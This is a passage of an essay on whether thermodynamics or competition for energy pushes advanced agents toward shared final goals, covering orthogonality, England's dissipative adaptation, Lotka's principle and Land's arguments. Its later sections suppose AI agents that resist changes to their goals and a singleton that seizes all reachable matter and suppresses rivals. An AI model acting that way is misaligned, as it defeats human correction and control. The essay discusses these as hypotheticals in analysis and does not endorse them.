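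A less efficient system can be a better predictor. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) studies a sensor that follows a signal rising and falling in a regular wave. A fast sensor reports the present level exactly, but that level alone doesn't show whether the signal is rising or falling. A slower sensor's lag removes this ambiguity and improves its predictions further ahead, but the sensor dissipates more energy. Whether the better predictions are worth the extra energy depends on what they are used for.

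Li (2026) argues in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that because erasing information gives off heat, an agent with limited power can handle only limited complexity and must represent the world in discrete symbols. The Landauer bound seems much too loose to force this, since a brain using 20 watts could erase nearly 10²² bits a second at that bound. Even in Li's scheme, an agent lumps observations together when the differences between them don't matter for its goal, so it must already have a goal.

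### What strong orthogonality allows

Yudkowsky states the strong form of the orthogonality thesis as the claim that a goal adds no difficulty to an agent's existence beyond that of computing how to achieve the goal. The weak form is only the claim that some possible agent makes paperclips for their own sake. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself.

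Yudkowsky explains the claim by imagining that rich aliens offer to pay us for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make many. According to the strong form of the claim, an agent that simply wants paperclips can be at least as good at making them as we would be if paid.

The comparison allows for goals that are hard for everyone. One of Yudkowsky's examples is to take a digital description of the universe's exact quantum state, run it through SHA512, a standard scrambling function, and make the result zero as often as possible. Another is to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. We couldn't do either for any fee, so the thesis doesn't imply that some agent could.

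Energy use doesn't affect the comparison, for the same reason. Stainless steel needles take the same energy to make whether the maker wants needles or wants the aliens' money, and either maker has to store a description of a needle. To refute strong orthogonality on energy grounds, someone would have to show that wanting the needles takes energy beyond what making them takes.

Yudkowsky counts only the search for outward actions as part of a goal's tractability, which leaves room for such a discovery. If agents had special difficulty continuing to want paperclips, or designing successors that wanted them, this would be evidence against the thesis.

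In comments on Yudkowsky's entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests that an agent's goal may have to inform its behavior at every level, down to small internal processes. A machine that uses a billionth of its petabyte of memory to store its goal has room for only one copy of a one-megabyte specification, so most of its parts would have to work without one. If those parts need the goal to do their jobs well, an agent with a complicated goal will require more storage and communication than an agent with a simple one.

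Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how small an efficiency penalty for having a particular goal would have to be. Yudkowsky would be satisfied if a paperclip maximizer could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had in mind a gap that shrinks to zero as agents become more sophisticated. He considers 99% confidence far too high even for the claim that a paperclip maximizer could be 50% as efficient, though he would still call that claim very likely. He also thinks the penalty is more likely to fall on agents with human values than on paperclip maximizers.

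Christiano's worry is reasonable, but it is about the design of minds. Copying a megabyte into a thousand parts of the machine would take about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules at the Landauer bound, so the energy overhead would have to come from something other than the second law. Even a small overhead could matter if agents with different goals were competing closely.

### Free energy as a shared means

The second law makes agents alike in that almost all of them have a use for more free energy. Omohundro (2008) argued that nearly all kinds of goal-seeking systems will be driven to acquire resources and use them efficiently, and Bostrom reached much the same view. Omohundro's example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a chess robot, which would want a more efficient search algorithm because it spends resources on the improvement once and benefits for as long as it operates. Omohundro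 (2007) argues that, at the physical level, the drive for efficiency leads to reversible computation and to moving matter gently enough to waste almost nothing.

Thermodynamics supports the prediction that advanced agents with different final goals may build similar equipment. A paperclip maximizer and a needle maker might build the same solar collectors and computers, and an observer who saw only this equipment could easily think they had the same goal.

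A paperclip maximizer and an agent that valued free energy for its own sake would both collect free energy. The maximizer would use its last megajoule to make up to 150 more paperclips, while the other agent would keep its last megajoule for as long as it could.

### Should a civilisation wait for the universe to cool?

In a disputed paper, *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggested that we see no aliens because old civilisations have gathered their resources and are now aestivating, the summer equivalent of hibernating. The minimum heat from erasing a bit is proportional to temperature, so a joule allows more erasures in a colder universe. The background radiation is now at 2.7 kelvin. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled below the constant radiation of an accelerating universe, which they put at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A civilisation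 that waited could therefore get about 10³⁰ times as many erasures from the same energy.

At that multiple, converting the Earth's mass into energy would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe today. Sandberg and colleagues admit the practical gain would be smaller. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum effects rather than heat would limit error correction. Near the final temperature, even a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat of one erasure. But cooling only to 10⁻⁸ kelvin would still multiply the number of erasures by nearly 300 million.

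"That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie" describes a civilisation that waits for the universe to cool before using most of its energy. The paper assumes that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, and it uses computation to measure how much value a civilisation could create, while noting that computation need not be anyone's final goal. The scenario also requires a patient civilisation whose goal depends on something that takes less energy at lower temperatures. The paper acknowledges that the scenario would fail for a civilisation that could turn energy directly into value without computing.

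Paperclips are nearly such a case. As the surroundings approach absolute zero, the free energy needed to split a mole of iron oxide rises from 742 to roughly 820 kilojoules. The work available from a megawatt of heat at 5,800 kelvin also rises, from 948 to nearly 1,000 kilowatts. These changes almost cancel, so iron output falls only slightly, from about 143 to about 136 grams a second. A paperclip maximizer that already has its fuel could therefore reduce the energy it needs for computation by waiting for its surroundings to cool, but not the energy it needs for smelting.

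Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that even a civilisation devoted to computing has no reason to wait yet. Their lead author is the Bennett who devised the reversible method of computing. They point out that a civilisation needn't send its entropy into the sky. It can put it into any store of matter that isn't yet in equilibrium, and the number of bits it can erase this way is

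N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

S is the entropy of the store and S_max is the most it could have with the same energy.

Take two blocks that each need 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 200. An engine running between them can power the erasures and put the entropy into the cooler block, until both are at 300 kelvin. The entropy of the blocks rises by

1,000 × ln(300/400) + 1,000 × ln(300/200) ≈ 118 J/K

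which is enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁵ erasures. The temperature of the sky doesn't enter the calculation. The blocks also keep all their energy, so the civilisation can still wait and exploit the difference between the warm blocks and a colder sky later. It has lost nothing by starting early.

Once everything the civilisation controls has reached the same temperature, waiting does increase the number of erasures it can make. If it ran its engine each time the sky cooled a little, it would get almost none. Halving the size of the steps doubles their number but cuts the erasures in each step to a quarter, so the total shrinks toward zero as the steps get smaller. If it waited and ran the engine once, at the end, it would get the large gain that Sandberg and colleagues describe.

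But Bennett and colleagues think even this can be put off. The civilisation could build a huge insulated box around some of the background radiation and use that as a fresh store to run its engine against. It could repeat this as long as there was unclaimed matter to build with. They conclude that waiting makes sense only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and exhausted it. Until then, the cooling sky is a further reason to seize as much matter as possible, even inert matter.

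They model the expanding universe only as a bath whose temperature falls, and they warn that a finite supply of background photons could undermine both sides' conclusions. Within that model their reply seems right, because it relies only on the entropy balance, whereas the case for waiting assumes that all of a store's energy is free energy and that the store has no room for entropy.

Bennett and colleagues add that the same reasoning applies beyond computing. A civilisation that wanted to make galaxy-sized works of art, and used most of its energy to overcome friction, would have the same reasons to start now or to wait. Once everything within reach was at one temperature, a paperclip maximizer would also have to wait for a colder sky before it could smelt any more iron.

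## Does matter driven by a flow of energy drift toward particular goals?

Arguments from an energy budget assume an agent that already has a goal. Another argument for convergence begins with how matter becomes organised. Sunlight, electric current and chemical fuel push matter away from equilibrium, where it often forms patterns it wouldn't form otherwise. The second law allows these patterns but doesn't predict them. If another principle of physics predicts them and drives matter toward one kind of organisation, it might also shape the goals of any minds that eventually form from that matter.

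This idea comes mainly from Jeremy England's work, which is based on an exact result about how likely a process is to run backwards.

### A process and its reverse

A book slides across a table and stops. Friction has turned its energy of motion into the jiggling of atoms in the book and the table. Mechanics allows the reverse, in which the atoms all happen to push the same way and the book takes off, and in 1999 Gavin Crooks derived how much less likely the reverse is. For a system in a heat bath at temperature T,

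P(path) / P(reversed path) = e^(Q/kT)

A path here is a complete microscopic history, and Q is the heat that passes into the bath along that path. The reversed path begins where the first one ended, with every velocity flipped. If an outside force changed during the process, it goes through the same changes in reverse order.

A path that releases kT ln 2 of heat is twice as likely as its reverse, and one that releases 10kT is about 22,000 times as likely. A one-kilogram book moving at one metre per second releases half a joule as it slides to a stop, which at 300 kelvin is 1.2 × 10²⁰ kT. The odds against the reverse are a number with about 5 × 10¹⁹ digits.

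Crooks's relation holds however strongly an outside force drives the system, so it applies far from equilibrium, where living things operate. But it compares a path only with its own reverse. If a book would release the same heat by sliding left or right, the relation does not predict which way it will slide. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) raises this limit when discussing England's idea, which it calls "still somewhat controversial". Paths that absorb work are more likely than their own reverses, but not necessarily more likely than other paths.

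### The heat of making a copy

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, first applied this reasoning to things that copy themselves. Someone with a microscope sees one bacterium or two, and not the path of every atom. Averaging Crooks's relation over all the paths from one to two gives

entropy produced ≥ k ln [P(one → two) / P(two → one)]

If a molecule copies itself once an hour (rate g) and a copy turns back into its raw materials about once in ten years (rate δ), the ratio g/δ is about 88,000. Each copying must then produce entropy of at least k ln(g/δ), or about 11.4k, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin that means at least 4.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat, provided the copying leaves the internal entropy unchanged. The minimum rises if the molecule copies itself faster or if the copies last longer.

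*Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived England's relation by a different method and concluded that it rests on "serious physical ideas". It lists as one consequence that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. Faster growth is not guaranteed, because England's result sets only a minimum for the heat released, and a replicator can give off far more than that while growing slowly.

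*Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) argues that England's formula doesn't link the growth and decay rates that biologists measure. Crooks's relation compares copying with the same process run backwards, in which the copy turns back into the food and fuel it came from. Molecules and bacteria usually fall apart in other ways, and the heat released by copying doesn't limit how fast those happen. The objection concerns what England's formula means for real organisms and leaves Crooks's relation intact.

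### Comparing two outcomes

Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, asked which of two things driven matter will turn into. Suppose an outside force drives a system for a while, after which it could be in state A or state B. The relation between a process and its reverse holds for each outcome, and dividing one version by the other gives the odds. One way to write the result is

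ln [P(A) / P(B)] = ΔE + ΔR + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where each Δ means the value for A minus the value for B.

E is the equilibrium weight, which is higher for states of low free energy. With no drive and enough time, E alone determines the odds.

R is the ease of reversal, the logarithm of the chance that the system would return from that state to its starting point in the same length of time. A system more easily reaches a state it can more easily leave because much of R reflects the height of the barriers along the way, and a low barrier is easier to cross from either side.

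Ψ is the average work that the drive does on the system on the way to that state, divided by kT. If the free energy is the same at the end as at the start, the system has dissipated all this work. Φ is a correction for how much the work varies from one trip to another. The two combine as

Ψ − Φ = −ln ⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩

where W is the work absorbed on a trip and the brackets mean an average over trips.

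The correction can be large. Suppose half the trips to A absorb no work and half absorb 20kT. The average is then 10kT, Φ is 9.31, and Ψ − Φ is 0.69. Now suppose every trip to B absorbs exactly 5kT, so Φ is zero and Ψ − Φ is 5. If the other two terms are the same for both states, the system is about 74 times as likely to end up in B, although trips to A dissipate twice as much on average. An earlier draft, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), states explicitly that their theory does not predict that matter will follow the paths with the highest average dissipation.

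Dissipation in a steady state doesn't change the odds either, because however fast the system dissipates, its Φ exactly cancels its Ψ over any stretch of time. Only dissipation that accompanies a change of state can change the odds.

To illustrate the equation, Perunov and colleagues imagine a particle in the middle valley of three. The bath's jostling occasionally kicks it over one of the two hills beside it, and since the hills are equally high, it is as likely to go left as right. Then a drive makes the left hill and the left valley rise and fall together, many times between hops. If the hills are 10kT high and the drive moves the left side up and down by 5kT, the particle is e⁵, or about 150, times as likely to hop left as right when the left hill is at its lowest. Averaged over a whole cycle, it is about 27 times as likely. The left valley is at its lowest at the same moment as the left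 hill, so a hop into it then releases 5kT of heat.

In this example, the leftward drift and the release of heat are related exactly as the equation requires, since the ratio at the favourable moment is e^ΔΨ. The return trip is equally hard from both sides because Perunov and colleagues designed the drive that way.

England's more ambitious proposal, dissipative adaptation, generalises this. Energy from a drive can carry matter over a barrier that it would rarely cross through the bath's jostling alone. If the matter then gives off that energy as heat, it can't use that energy to cross back. Changes of shape that happen while the matter is absorbing energy well are therefore harder to undo than other changes, and they should accumulate.

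How well a shape absorbs energy depends on the frequency driving it. Pushing a swing works best in time with its motion, and a clump of atoms likewise has natural frequencies that depend on how its atoms are arranged. After a long period of driving at one frequency, the clump's shape should show signs of having once been good at absorbing energy at that frequency. The argument doesn't require the clump to copy itself. Perunov and colleagues compare the process to Darwinian evolution and treat population growth as one especially reliable way of dissipating energy.

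### Testing the idea on toy chemistry

In *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, Kachman, Owen and England (2017) simulated particles that move randomly and react with one another while a force pushes on them at a regular frequency. The mixture could take many forms, and no rule in the simulation explicitly favoured those that resonated with the force, but over time the mixture developed a resonance at the force's frequency. Kachman and colleagues found that the extra work these resonant structures absorbed was essential to keeping them stable.

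In *Spontaneous Fine-Tuning to Environment in Many-Species Chemical Reaction Networks*, Horowitz and England (2017) simulated a mixture of chemicals with randomly connected reactions. An outside source of energy could push strongly on the reactions, but only at rare combinations of concentrations that a mixture wandering without bias would seldom reach. In the long run, however, the simulated networks favoured states finely tuned to an extreme of the outside push.

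Some laboratory evidence is also suggestive. Perunov and colleagues cite an experiment in which silver nanorods assembled under light of different colours, and each assembly came to resonate at the frequency of the light it had formed in. In another experiment, researchers put forty metal beads in oil under a high voltage. The beads gathered into branching chains that carried more current, and so dissipated more energy, than their initial random arrangement.

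These results make it plausible that some driven systems become tuned to their surroundings without natural selection. They don't show how common this is, because both simulations used simplified chemistry and gave the system a wide range of states that differed in how strongly the drive acted on them.

These results also count against the idea that driven matter has a single destination. Kachman and colleagues found resonance at the frequency of the drive, so a different drive frequency would favour a different structure. If we described the mixture as having a goal, we would have to say that the goal changed whenever the frequency did.

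Even then, the word "goal" would be misleading. *Does adaptation lead to a molecular Darwinism?*, a Chemistry World commentary on Horowitz and England's work, warns against being too quick to interpret apparent fine-tuning as serving a function. In the simulation, the bias toward a rare state comes from differences in how likely each change is to reverse, even though the mixture looks as if it had been searching for that state. Like a hurricane, the mixture has at most what van Hateren calls an "as if" goal.

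### When the equation can't predict the outcome

Matter that has absorbed energy doesn't necessarily become better at absorbing more. If a singer holds a note at a wine glass's natural frequency, the glass may absorb enough energy to shatter, and the shards then hardly respond to the note. Perunov and colleagues, who give this example, expect dissipation to grow when it drives a process that reinforces itself, such as replication, and to fall when it destroys the structure that absorbs the energy. England therefore doesn't claim that dissipation must always increase. Anyone who infers from his work that matter, or the minds made of it, will use ever more energy has to show why they would behave more like replicators than like the glass.

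The ease of reversal causes a more serious difficulty. The logarithm of a single outcome's probability is the sum of R, Ψ − Φ and terms for equilibrium. For a likely outcome, this logarithm is close to zero, so a large amount of dissipation has to come with an equally large negative R. For a process that gives off half a joule at 300 kelvin, as the sliding book did, each is about 10²⁰ in size. Telling whether one such outcome was even three times as likely as another would require knowing R to about one part in 10²⁰.

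Nobody can calculate R that accurately for even a moderately complex system. Perunov and colleagues say this would seem to require the rate of every possible transition in the system, in which case one might as well simulate the system.

Perunov and colleagues partly solve a related problem, which is that an average of e^(−W/kT) depends heavily on very rare events. A seed in a pot could, in principle, do nothing for weeks and then assemble itself into a plant in the last ten seconds. Such a history would contribute enormously to the average, although a million repetitions of the experiment would never produce one. They therefore average only over typical histories, in which the seed grows gradually. That makes the work measurable, but R becomes the probability that a plant shrinks back into a seed by exactly reversing its normal growth, and no experiment will ever measure that probability.

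England's argument instead compares outcomes that have equal R. Because a large collection of atoms has so many possible arrangements, he expects a huge and varied set of them to be equally easy to reach. The most likely outcomes in this set must have an exceptional history of steady dissipation. The reasoning is sound for outcomes with equal R, but there is no reason to expect equal R for any two outcomes that interest us, such as a living planet and a dead one.

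In one of Perunov and colleagues' examples, two types of replicator, A and B, start with one member each, and B copies itself twice as fast. The reversal rate is the same for both, and is e¹⁰⁰ times smaller than A's growth rate. The first copy of A produces 100k of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, and the first copy of B produces 100.7k. B takes over, and among outcomes with the same total population, those with the most B have produced the most entropy.

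But if A were e¹⁰ times harder to reverse, its first copy would produce 110k, well above B's figure, and B would still take over because neither growth rate would change. The equation would still hold, since a change in R would offset the extra dissipation. Predicting the winner from dissipation per copy alone would therefore give the wrong answer.

### A tree and bare soil

Popular accounts tend to leave out these conditions. *Fuel Cuts, Part 2* (Knudson, 2019) presents the two simulations of 2017 as experiments that support a physical explanation for the origin of life, and describes living structures as ever more powerful furnaces for turning energy into waste heat. It quotes England as saying that if you shine a light on a random clump of atoms for long enough, "it should not be so surprising that you get a plant".

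A plant, though, dissipates sunlight hardly any better than the ground it grows in. Suppose 1,000 watts of sunlight fall on each square metre, and dark soil and a canopy of leaves both absorb 900 of them. The soil turns all 900 watts into heat, which at 300 kelvin adds 3.00 joules per kelvin to the entropy of the surroundings every second. The plant might store 2% of the energy it absorbs in sugar and wood, so it gives off 882 watts of heat and adds 2.94 joules per kelvin every second. It releases the rest later, when it burns the sugar or the wood rots.

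Real differences can be larger and can go either way. Pale, dry soil reflects more light than leaves, and evaporating water keeps a canopy cooler than bare ground. Every three degrees of cooling adds about 1% to the entropy per joule. A sheet of metal painted black would probably absorb more light than either soil or leaves. Whether there is a tree depends much more on seeds, water and chemistry, which enter the equation through E and R.

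A defender of England could fairly object that the comparison should draw the boundary around the leaf's atoms alone. Carbon dioxide and water vapour let visible light through, but the same atoms absorb it strongly once they are part of a leaf, so arranging them that way greatly increases how much sunlight they dissipate. This may even help to explain some early steps in chemistry. But the light that passes through the air would have turned into heat at the ground a moment later, so the advantage almost disappears when the boundary includes the soil. The objection therefore can't support a claim about what the planet as a whole tends toward.

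We can roughly compare the Earth and the Moon on that scale because they are the same distance from the Sun. The Moon absorbs about 88% of the sunlight that reaches it, and the Earth about 70%. The Moon's bare rock gets hot by day and gives off most of its heat at around 340 kelvin, while the Earth radiates to space at an effective temperature of about 255 kelvin. If we treat the radiation as ordinary heat, the Moon adds about 2.6 joules per kelvin of entropy to its surroundings for every 1,000 joules of sunlight that reach it, and the Earth adds about 2.7. The slight difference comes more from clouds, air and rotation than from life.

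England's comparison also needs a drive and a heat bath outside the system. For the Earth, sunlight is the drive and cold space is the heat bath. The universe as a whole has no outside source of work, as far as anyone knows, so the comparison doesn't apply to it. This is a problem for the effective accelerationists who cite England's work when they describe a "will of the universe".

### Does dissipation go to a maximum or a minimum?

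An older proposal, the principle of maximum entropy production, is bolder than England's. It holds that when a driven system could settle into any of several steady states, it settles into the one that produces entropy fastest. Its best-known success concerns the climate. Winds and ocean currents carry heat from the tropics to the poles and produce entropy at the rate

F × (1/T_cold − 1/T_hot)

where F is the flow of heat. With no flow, the rate is zero. With a flow so strong that it evened out the temperatures, the rate would be zero again. The maximum is somewhere between, and in 1975 the meteorologist Garth Paltridge found that assuming it gave a fairly realistic pattern of temperatures and cloud.

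The principle's good fit to one planet doesn't establish it as a law. Roderick Dewar tried to derive it from information theory in papers of 2003 and 2005. Geoffrey Grinstein and Ralph Linsker replied in 2007 that an error invalidates the derivation for systems far from equilibrium, where flows are no longer proportional to the forces behind them and where the principle would be most useful.

Closer to equilibrium, a theorem by Ilya Prigogine appears to give the opposite answer. If flows are proportional to forces, a steady state produces entropy at the lowest rate its constraints allow. For example, when a current of 3 amperes divides between a 1-ohm resistor and a 2-ohm resistor at the same temperature, 2 amperes flow through the first and 1 ampere through the second. This produces 4 + 2 = 6 watts of heat. An even split would produce 6.75 watts, and sending all the current through the 2-ohm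 resistor would produce 18.

Prigogine's theorem does not strictly contradict the maximum principle, because it compares a steady state with nearby states that aren't steady, whereas the maximum principle compares possible steady states with one another. England's account is compatible with the theorem, since a system can dissipate extra energy while it relaxes into a steady state that dissipates as little as possible. Perunov and colleagues say their result differs from the maximum principle because it concerns the history of a state and accounts for fluctuations.

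It would be strange to infer a final goal from any of this. The current in the two resistors minimises heat, but an engineer who uses them, or an intelligent machine that contains them, need not want to. Even if Paltridge was right about the atmosphere, forecasters could still hope for any kind of weather.

### Keeping futures open

Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer made a more direct attempt to connect entropy with intelligence in 2013. They proposed a "causal entropic force", which pushes a system toward states from which many different futures are possible:

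force = T_c × (slope of S_c)

S_c is the entropy of all the paths the system could follow over a fixed period ahead, and T_c sets the strength of the push. In the simulations, a particle in a box moved to the middle, where it had the most freedom. A cart moved in a way that kept a pole balanced upright. Discs interacted with other discs in ways that resembled tool use and cooperation.

The simulations show that a rule for keeping options open can produce behavior that looks clever, but not that nature follows the rule. Wissner-Gross and Freer added a force to the equations of motion that pushes matter according to how many future paths are open to it, much as a programmer might instruct a robot to stay flexible. No known force does this, and ordinary entropy depends on how many arrangements fit the present state. A gas molecule spends as much time near the walls of a box as in the middle,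 and a real pendulum with no motor ends up hanging down.

Flexibility is useful to many agents, but most of them eventually want to use it to achieve some other goal. Suppose one door leads to eight paths and another leads to two, and the only paperclips in the building are behind the second door. The causal entropic force would push a walker through the first door, while a paperclip maximizer would go through the second unless it expected the first to lead to more paperclips later.

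### Different goals with the same history of dissipation

England's work supports a real tendency better than either of these proposals does. But his equation does not favor one goal over another if both involve absorbing the same work in the same way. The robot on the level bench can stack paperclips at the east or west end. If everything else about the set-up is symmetrical, including the drive and the starting state, all four terms are equal for the two outcomes. The logarithm of the odds is then zero, so the outcomes are equally likely.

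For a less artificial example, suppose a company trains two chess programs on identical computers for a month, rewarding one for winning and the other for losing. The computers draw about the same power and give off about the same heat. The training shapes both programs' settings, but one program ends up playing to win and the other to lose. The difference comes from the sign of the reward, and reversing a sign takes almost no energy.

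Some goals do affect how much energy an agent absorbs. A machine that wants to run a thousand furnaces will absorb more than one that wants to sit idle, and in some environments matter might be more likely to form the first kind. That isn't certain, though, because Ψ measures the work absorbed while a thing was forming, and the thing may not keep absorbing work afterwards. A factory could use a megawatt for a year to build a machine whose only final goal was to use as little power as possible.

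## Would competition for energy select some final goals over others?

If agents compete for free energy, natural selection might leave a world full of agents with similar goals, even though the physics of driven matter does not itself produce that result. A machine that wants to use as little power as possible may be easy to build, but it probably won't build many more like itself, and neighbours that wanted more power would soon outnumber it. This is a better argument for convergence than any that relies on entropy alone, because natural selection has shaped what animals want.

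### Lotka's principle

Ludwig Boltzmann remarked that living things compete above all for available energy, by which he meant roughly free energy. Alfred Lotka, an American biophysicist, turned this into a principle. In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), he argued that the advantage must go to the organisms best at capturing available energy and directing it toward the survival of their species.

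At first, such organisms only take energy that their competitors would have used. But if some sunlight or food is going to waste, they can also increase the total flow of energy through living things, either by adding living matter or by turning over the same amount faster. Lotka illustrated faster turnover with American farming. If farmers could grow crops twice as fast and harvest them twice a year, the same land could feed twice as many people without any more crops standing in the fields at one time. He concluded that natural selection tends to make the flow of energy through the living world as large as the constraints allow.

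Lotka thought it merely probable that evolution as a whole increases the flow of energy, because selection can act only on the variants that turn up. He also admitted that the meaning of "compatible with the constraints" still had to be worked out. Where the supply of energy is fixed, he expected the organism that uses it most efficiently to win.

Bettencourt makes a stronger claim in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, writing that Lotka's idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics". Physics does imply that an organism with no free energy will die, but not that an organism with more of it will leave more descendants. Suppose one animal captures 100 units of energy a day and burns 80 to stay alive, while another captures 60 and burns 30. The second has 30 units left for growth and offspring, compared with 20 for the first, so the second kind will probably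 spread faster.

In *Energy and Evolution*, Van Valen avoids this problem by proposing that selection maximizes "expansive energy", the energy an organism uses for growth and reproduction. This proposal is more accurate, but it is closer to counting descendants and further from thermodynamics. *What did Lotka really say?* adds that Lotka's principle matches the principles of maximum or minimum entropy production only under stringent extra conditions, which are different for each principle.

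Even if Lotka was right, his principle describes what happens to populations, not what their members want. He asked whether humanity had been "unconsciously fulfilling a law of nature" by speeding up the circulation of matter. A farmer who doubles the harvest may want money or food, and the wheat captures sunlight without wanting anything.

### From energy to intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, applies selection directly to goals and predicts convergence on "intelligence optimization itself". Its author, who writes as Lumpenspace, told the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)* that he doesn't care much about thermodynamics but cares a lot about intelligence and evolution.

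Lumpenspace accepts that a paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. But he argues that among agents that improve themselves and compete in rich environments, goals that involve becoming more intelligent, keeping options open and understanding the world better have a systematic advantage over other goals. His reason is that intelligence helps in every niche, unlike a claw, which helps an animal in only one.

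*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also argues that a narrow goal takes effort to keep. A paperclip maximizer has to work out what counts as a paperclip each time its understanding of physics changes. It also has to turn down changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips, while defending itself against rivals that do neither of these things. If the competition is close, this extra work could make it lose.

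Much of this comes from the British philosopher Nick Land, whose writings Lumpenspace lists as a strong influence. Land's essay "Against Orthogonality", which *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes, begins with the drives Omohundro described, such as acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Land observes that even supporters of orthogonality admit that advanced intelligence brings these drives. Omohundro and Bostrom treat them as means to other ends, but Land thinks they are the only final goals that matter because, he argues, nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating an instrumental one.

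Selection may turn some means into ends. Parents presumably came to love their children because children with loving parents were more likely to survive, and parents now value their children for their own sake. But the same process also produced hunger, fear, curiosity and the enjoyment of sex. If it turns means into ends, it has created many different ones, and there is no obvious reason to regard intelligence as the ultimate end.

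Land also has an argument about self-improvement. In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he doesn't want people to be killed. Land's version of the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land calls the desire to take it the "will-to-think". According to Jessica Taylor's *Book review* of his *Xenosystems*, he regards refusing the pill as intentional stupidity, which is likely to lose if it comes to a fight.

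Land's pill suggests how a narrow goal could slow an agent down. A paperclip maximizer would want to check that it would still want paperclips after each upgrade. An agent that cared only about becoming more intelligent would have less to protect and could upgrade sooner, though it would also need to check for faults that might make it less intelligent or stop it caring about intelligence. The maximizer is at a disadvantage only to the extent that its checks take longer.

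### What can selection act on?

Competition for energy can select some final goals over others only if agents have different goals, pass them on to their successors, and grow at different rates because of them. The second law supplies none of these conditions. Wildfires obey it, compete for fuel, grow, and start new fires with their sparks, but they don't evolve. A fire started by a match burns the same way as one started by lightning in the same dry grass, because a new fire gets its character from its fuel and not from its parent.

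Agents with different final goals may grow at the same rate. Suppose a paperclip maximizer can double its machinery every year. If it turns a tonne of steel into paperclips today, it has a tonne of paperclips. If it builds machinery instead, it can have 1,024 tonnes of steel to use in ten years. An agent that values machinery for its own sake would also build machinery. As long as both keep building, they grow equally fast, so selection favors neither. Their growth rates differ only once the maximizer starts turning its machinery into paperclips, and it has good reason to delay that while a rival could take advantage.

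Lumpenspace anticipates this reply. He grants that an agent can gather resources without valuing them for their own sake, but says that its motives also have to survive reflection and surprises. This is a reasonable point about agents of limited intelligence. Evolution gave animals a direct liking for food, and few if any of them could have worked out that eating would help them leave descendants. A more intelligent agent has less need for such shortcuts. It can also adopt "gather resources" as a standing rule, without working it out from its goal of making paperclips every time. The advantage of valuing resources directly should shrink as agents become more intelligent, which is a problem for a theory about what the most intelligent agents will value.

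Selection would still eliminate some final goals. Agents that want to sit idle or destroy themselves will not spread far, and neither will very impatient agents. If an agent values a paperclip next year at less than half a paperclip today, it will make paperclips now instead of using the year to double its machinery. Competition could therefore favor patient and ambitious goals, but those goals could still be about paperclips, surgical needles or digits of pi.

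Competition also may not always favor more intelligence. One reader commented under the essay that ants are enormously successful because they are well adapted to their particular surroundings, and that huge numbers of simple, quickly copied agents might outcompete very clever ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us to control the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

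Another reader pointed out that thinking uses free energy, so selection should remove any intelligence that uses more than it brings in. The eventual winner might be a swarm of self-copying probes just clever enough to spread and consume whatever they find. Others replied that intelligence also helps obtain energy, as it has for humans, whose large brains are worthwhile as long as they bring in more than they use. For selection to favor ever more intelligence, each further improvement would also have to bring in more energy than it uses, and at some point there may be no discoveries left that would make this possible.

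Readers also disagreed about how easily goals survive a change in understanding. Lumpenspace argues that human drives have broadened as people have learned more, so that an urge to explore the next valley has become a project to map the cosmic microwave background. One reader replied that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after learning quantum mechanics, although it overturns their idea of what objects are. Another answered that gaining or losing a belief in God can greatly change a person's goals. A third said he knew his values were a by-product of evolution and still cared about them. A paperclip maximizer might likewise learn that its goal was an accident of training and go on making paperclips.

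Neither the weak nor the strong orthogonality thesis implies that every goal is equally likely to win a competition, so several readers complained that the essay attacks a claim nobody makes. But people do sometimes cite orthogonality as if it showed that advanced AI will probably have a strange goal, and Lumpenspace's argument is a fair answer to them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls "orthogonality" a poor name for a claim about what is possible.

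### An agent without rivals

A narrow agent might need to win only once, because selection between agents would stop if it gained control of everything within reach and prevented rivals from arising. Bostrom calls a world with a single top-level decision-maker a singleton. Lumpenspace regards this possibility as the strongest objection to his view. He replies that such an agent would still need great intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully predict. In the comments, he adds that Rome and the British Empire each dominated their own world for a time but did not escape selection.

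These tasks give the agent a reason to be intelligent, but not to value intelligence for its own sake. The comparison with empires is also weak. Empires had neighbours, and their people died and left their positions to others with different ideas. A machine can copy its goal exactly, and selection can't act on a goal that doesn't vary.

Suppose each copy's goal comes with a 256-bit checksum, a short code calculated from the text of the goal. A random change to the text has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of leaving the code the same. If 10⁵³ machines each had such a change every second for ten billion years, the chance of even one change going undetected would be less than one in a million.

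But a checksum protects only the text. Two machines with the same text might come to interpret it differently as they learn, and an agent like a neural network may have no separate text to protect. A singleton might also split into factions whose goals had diverged in this way. Lumpenspace's objection therefore has some force against agents that keep learning in many separate places, especially places light years apart.

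### How many doublings are there?

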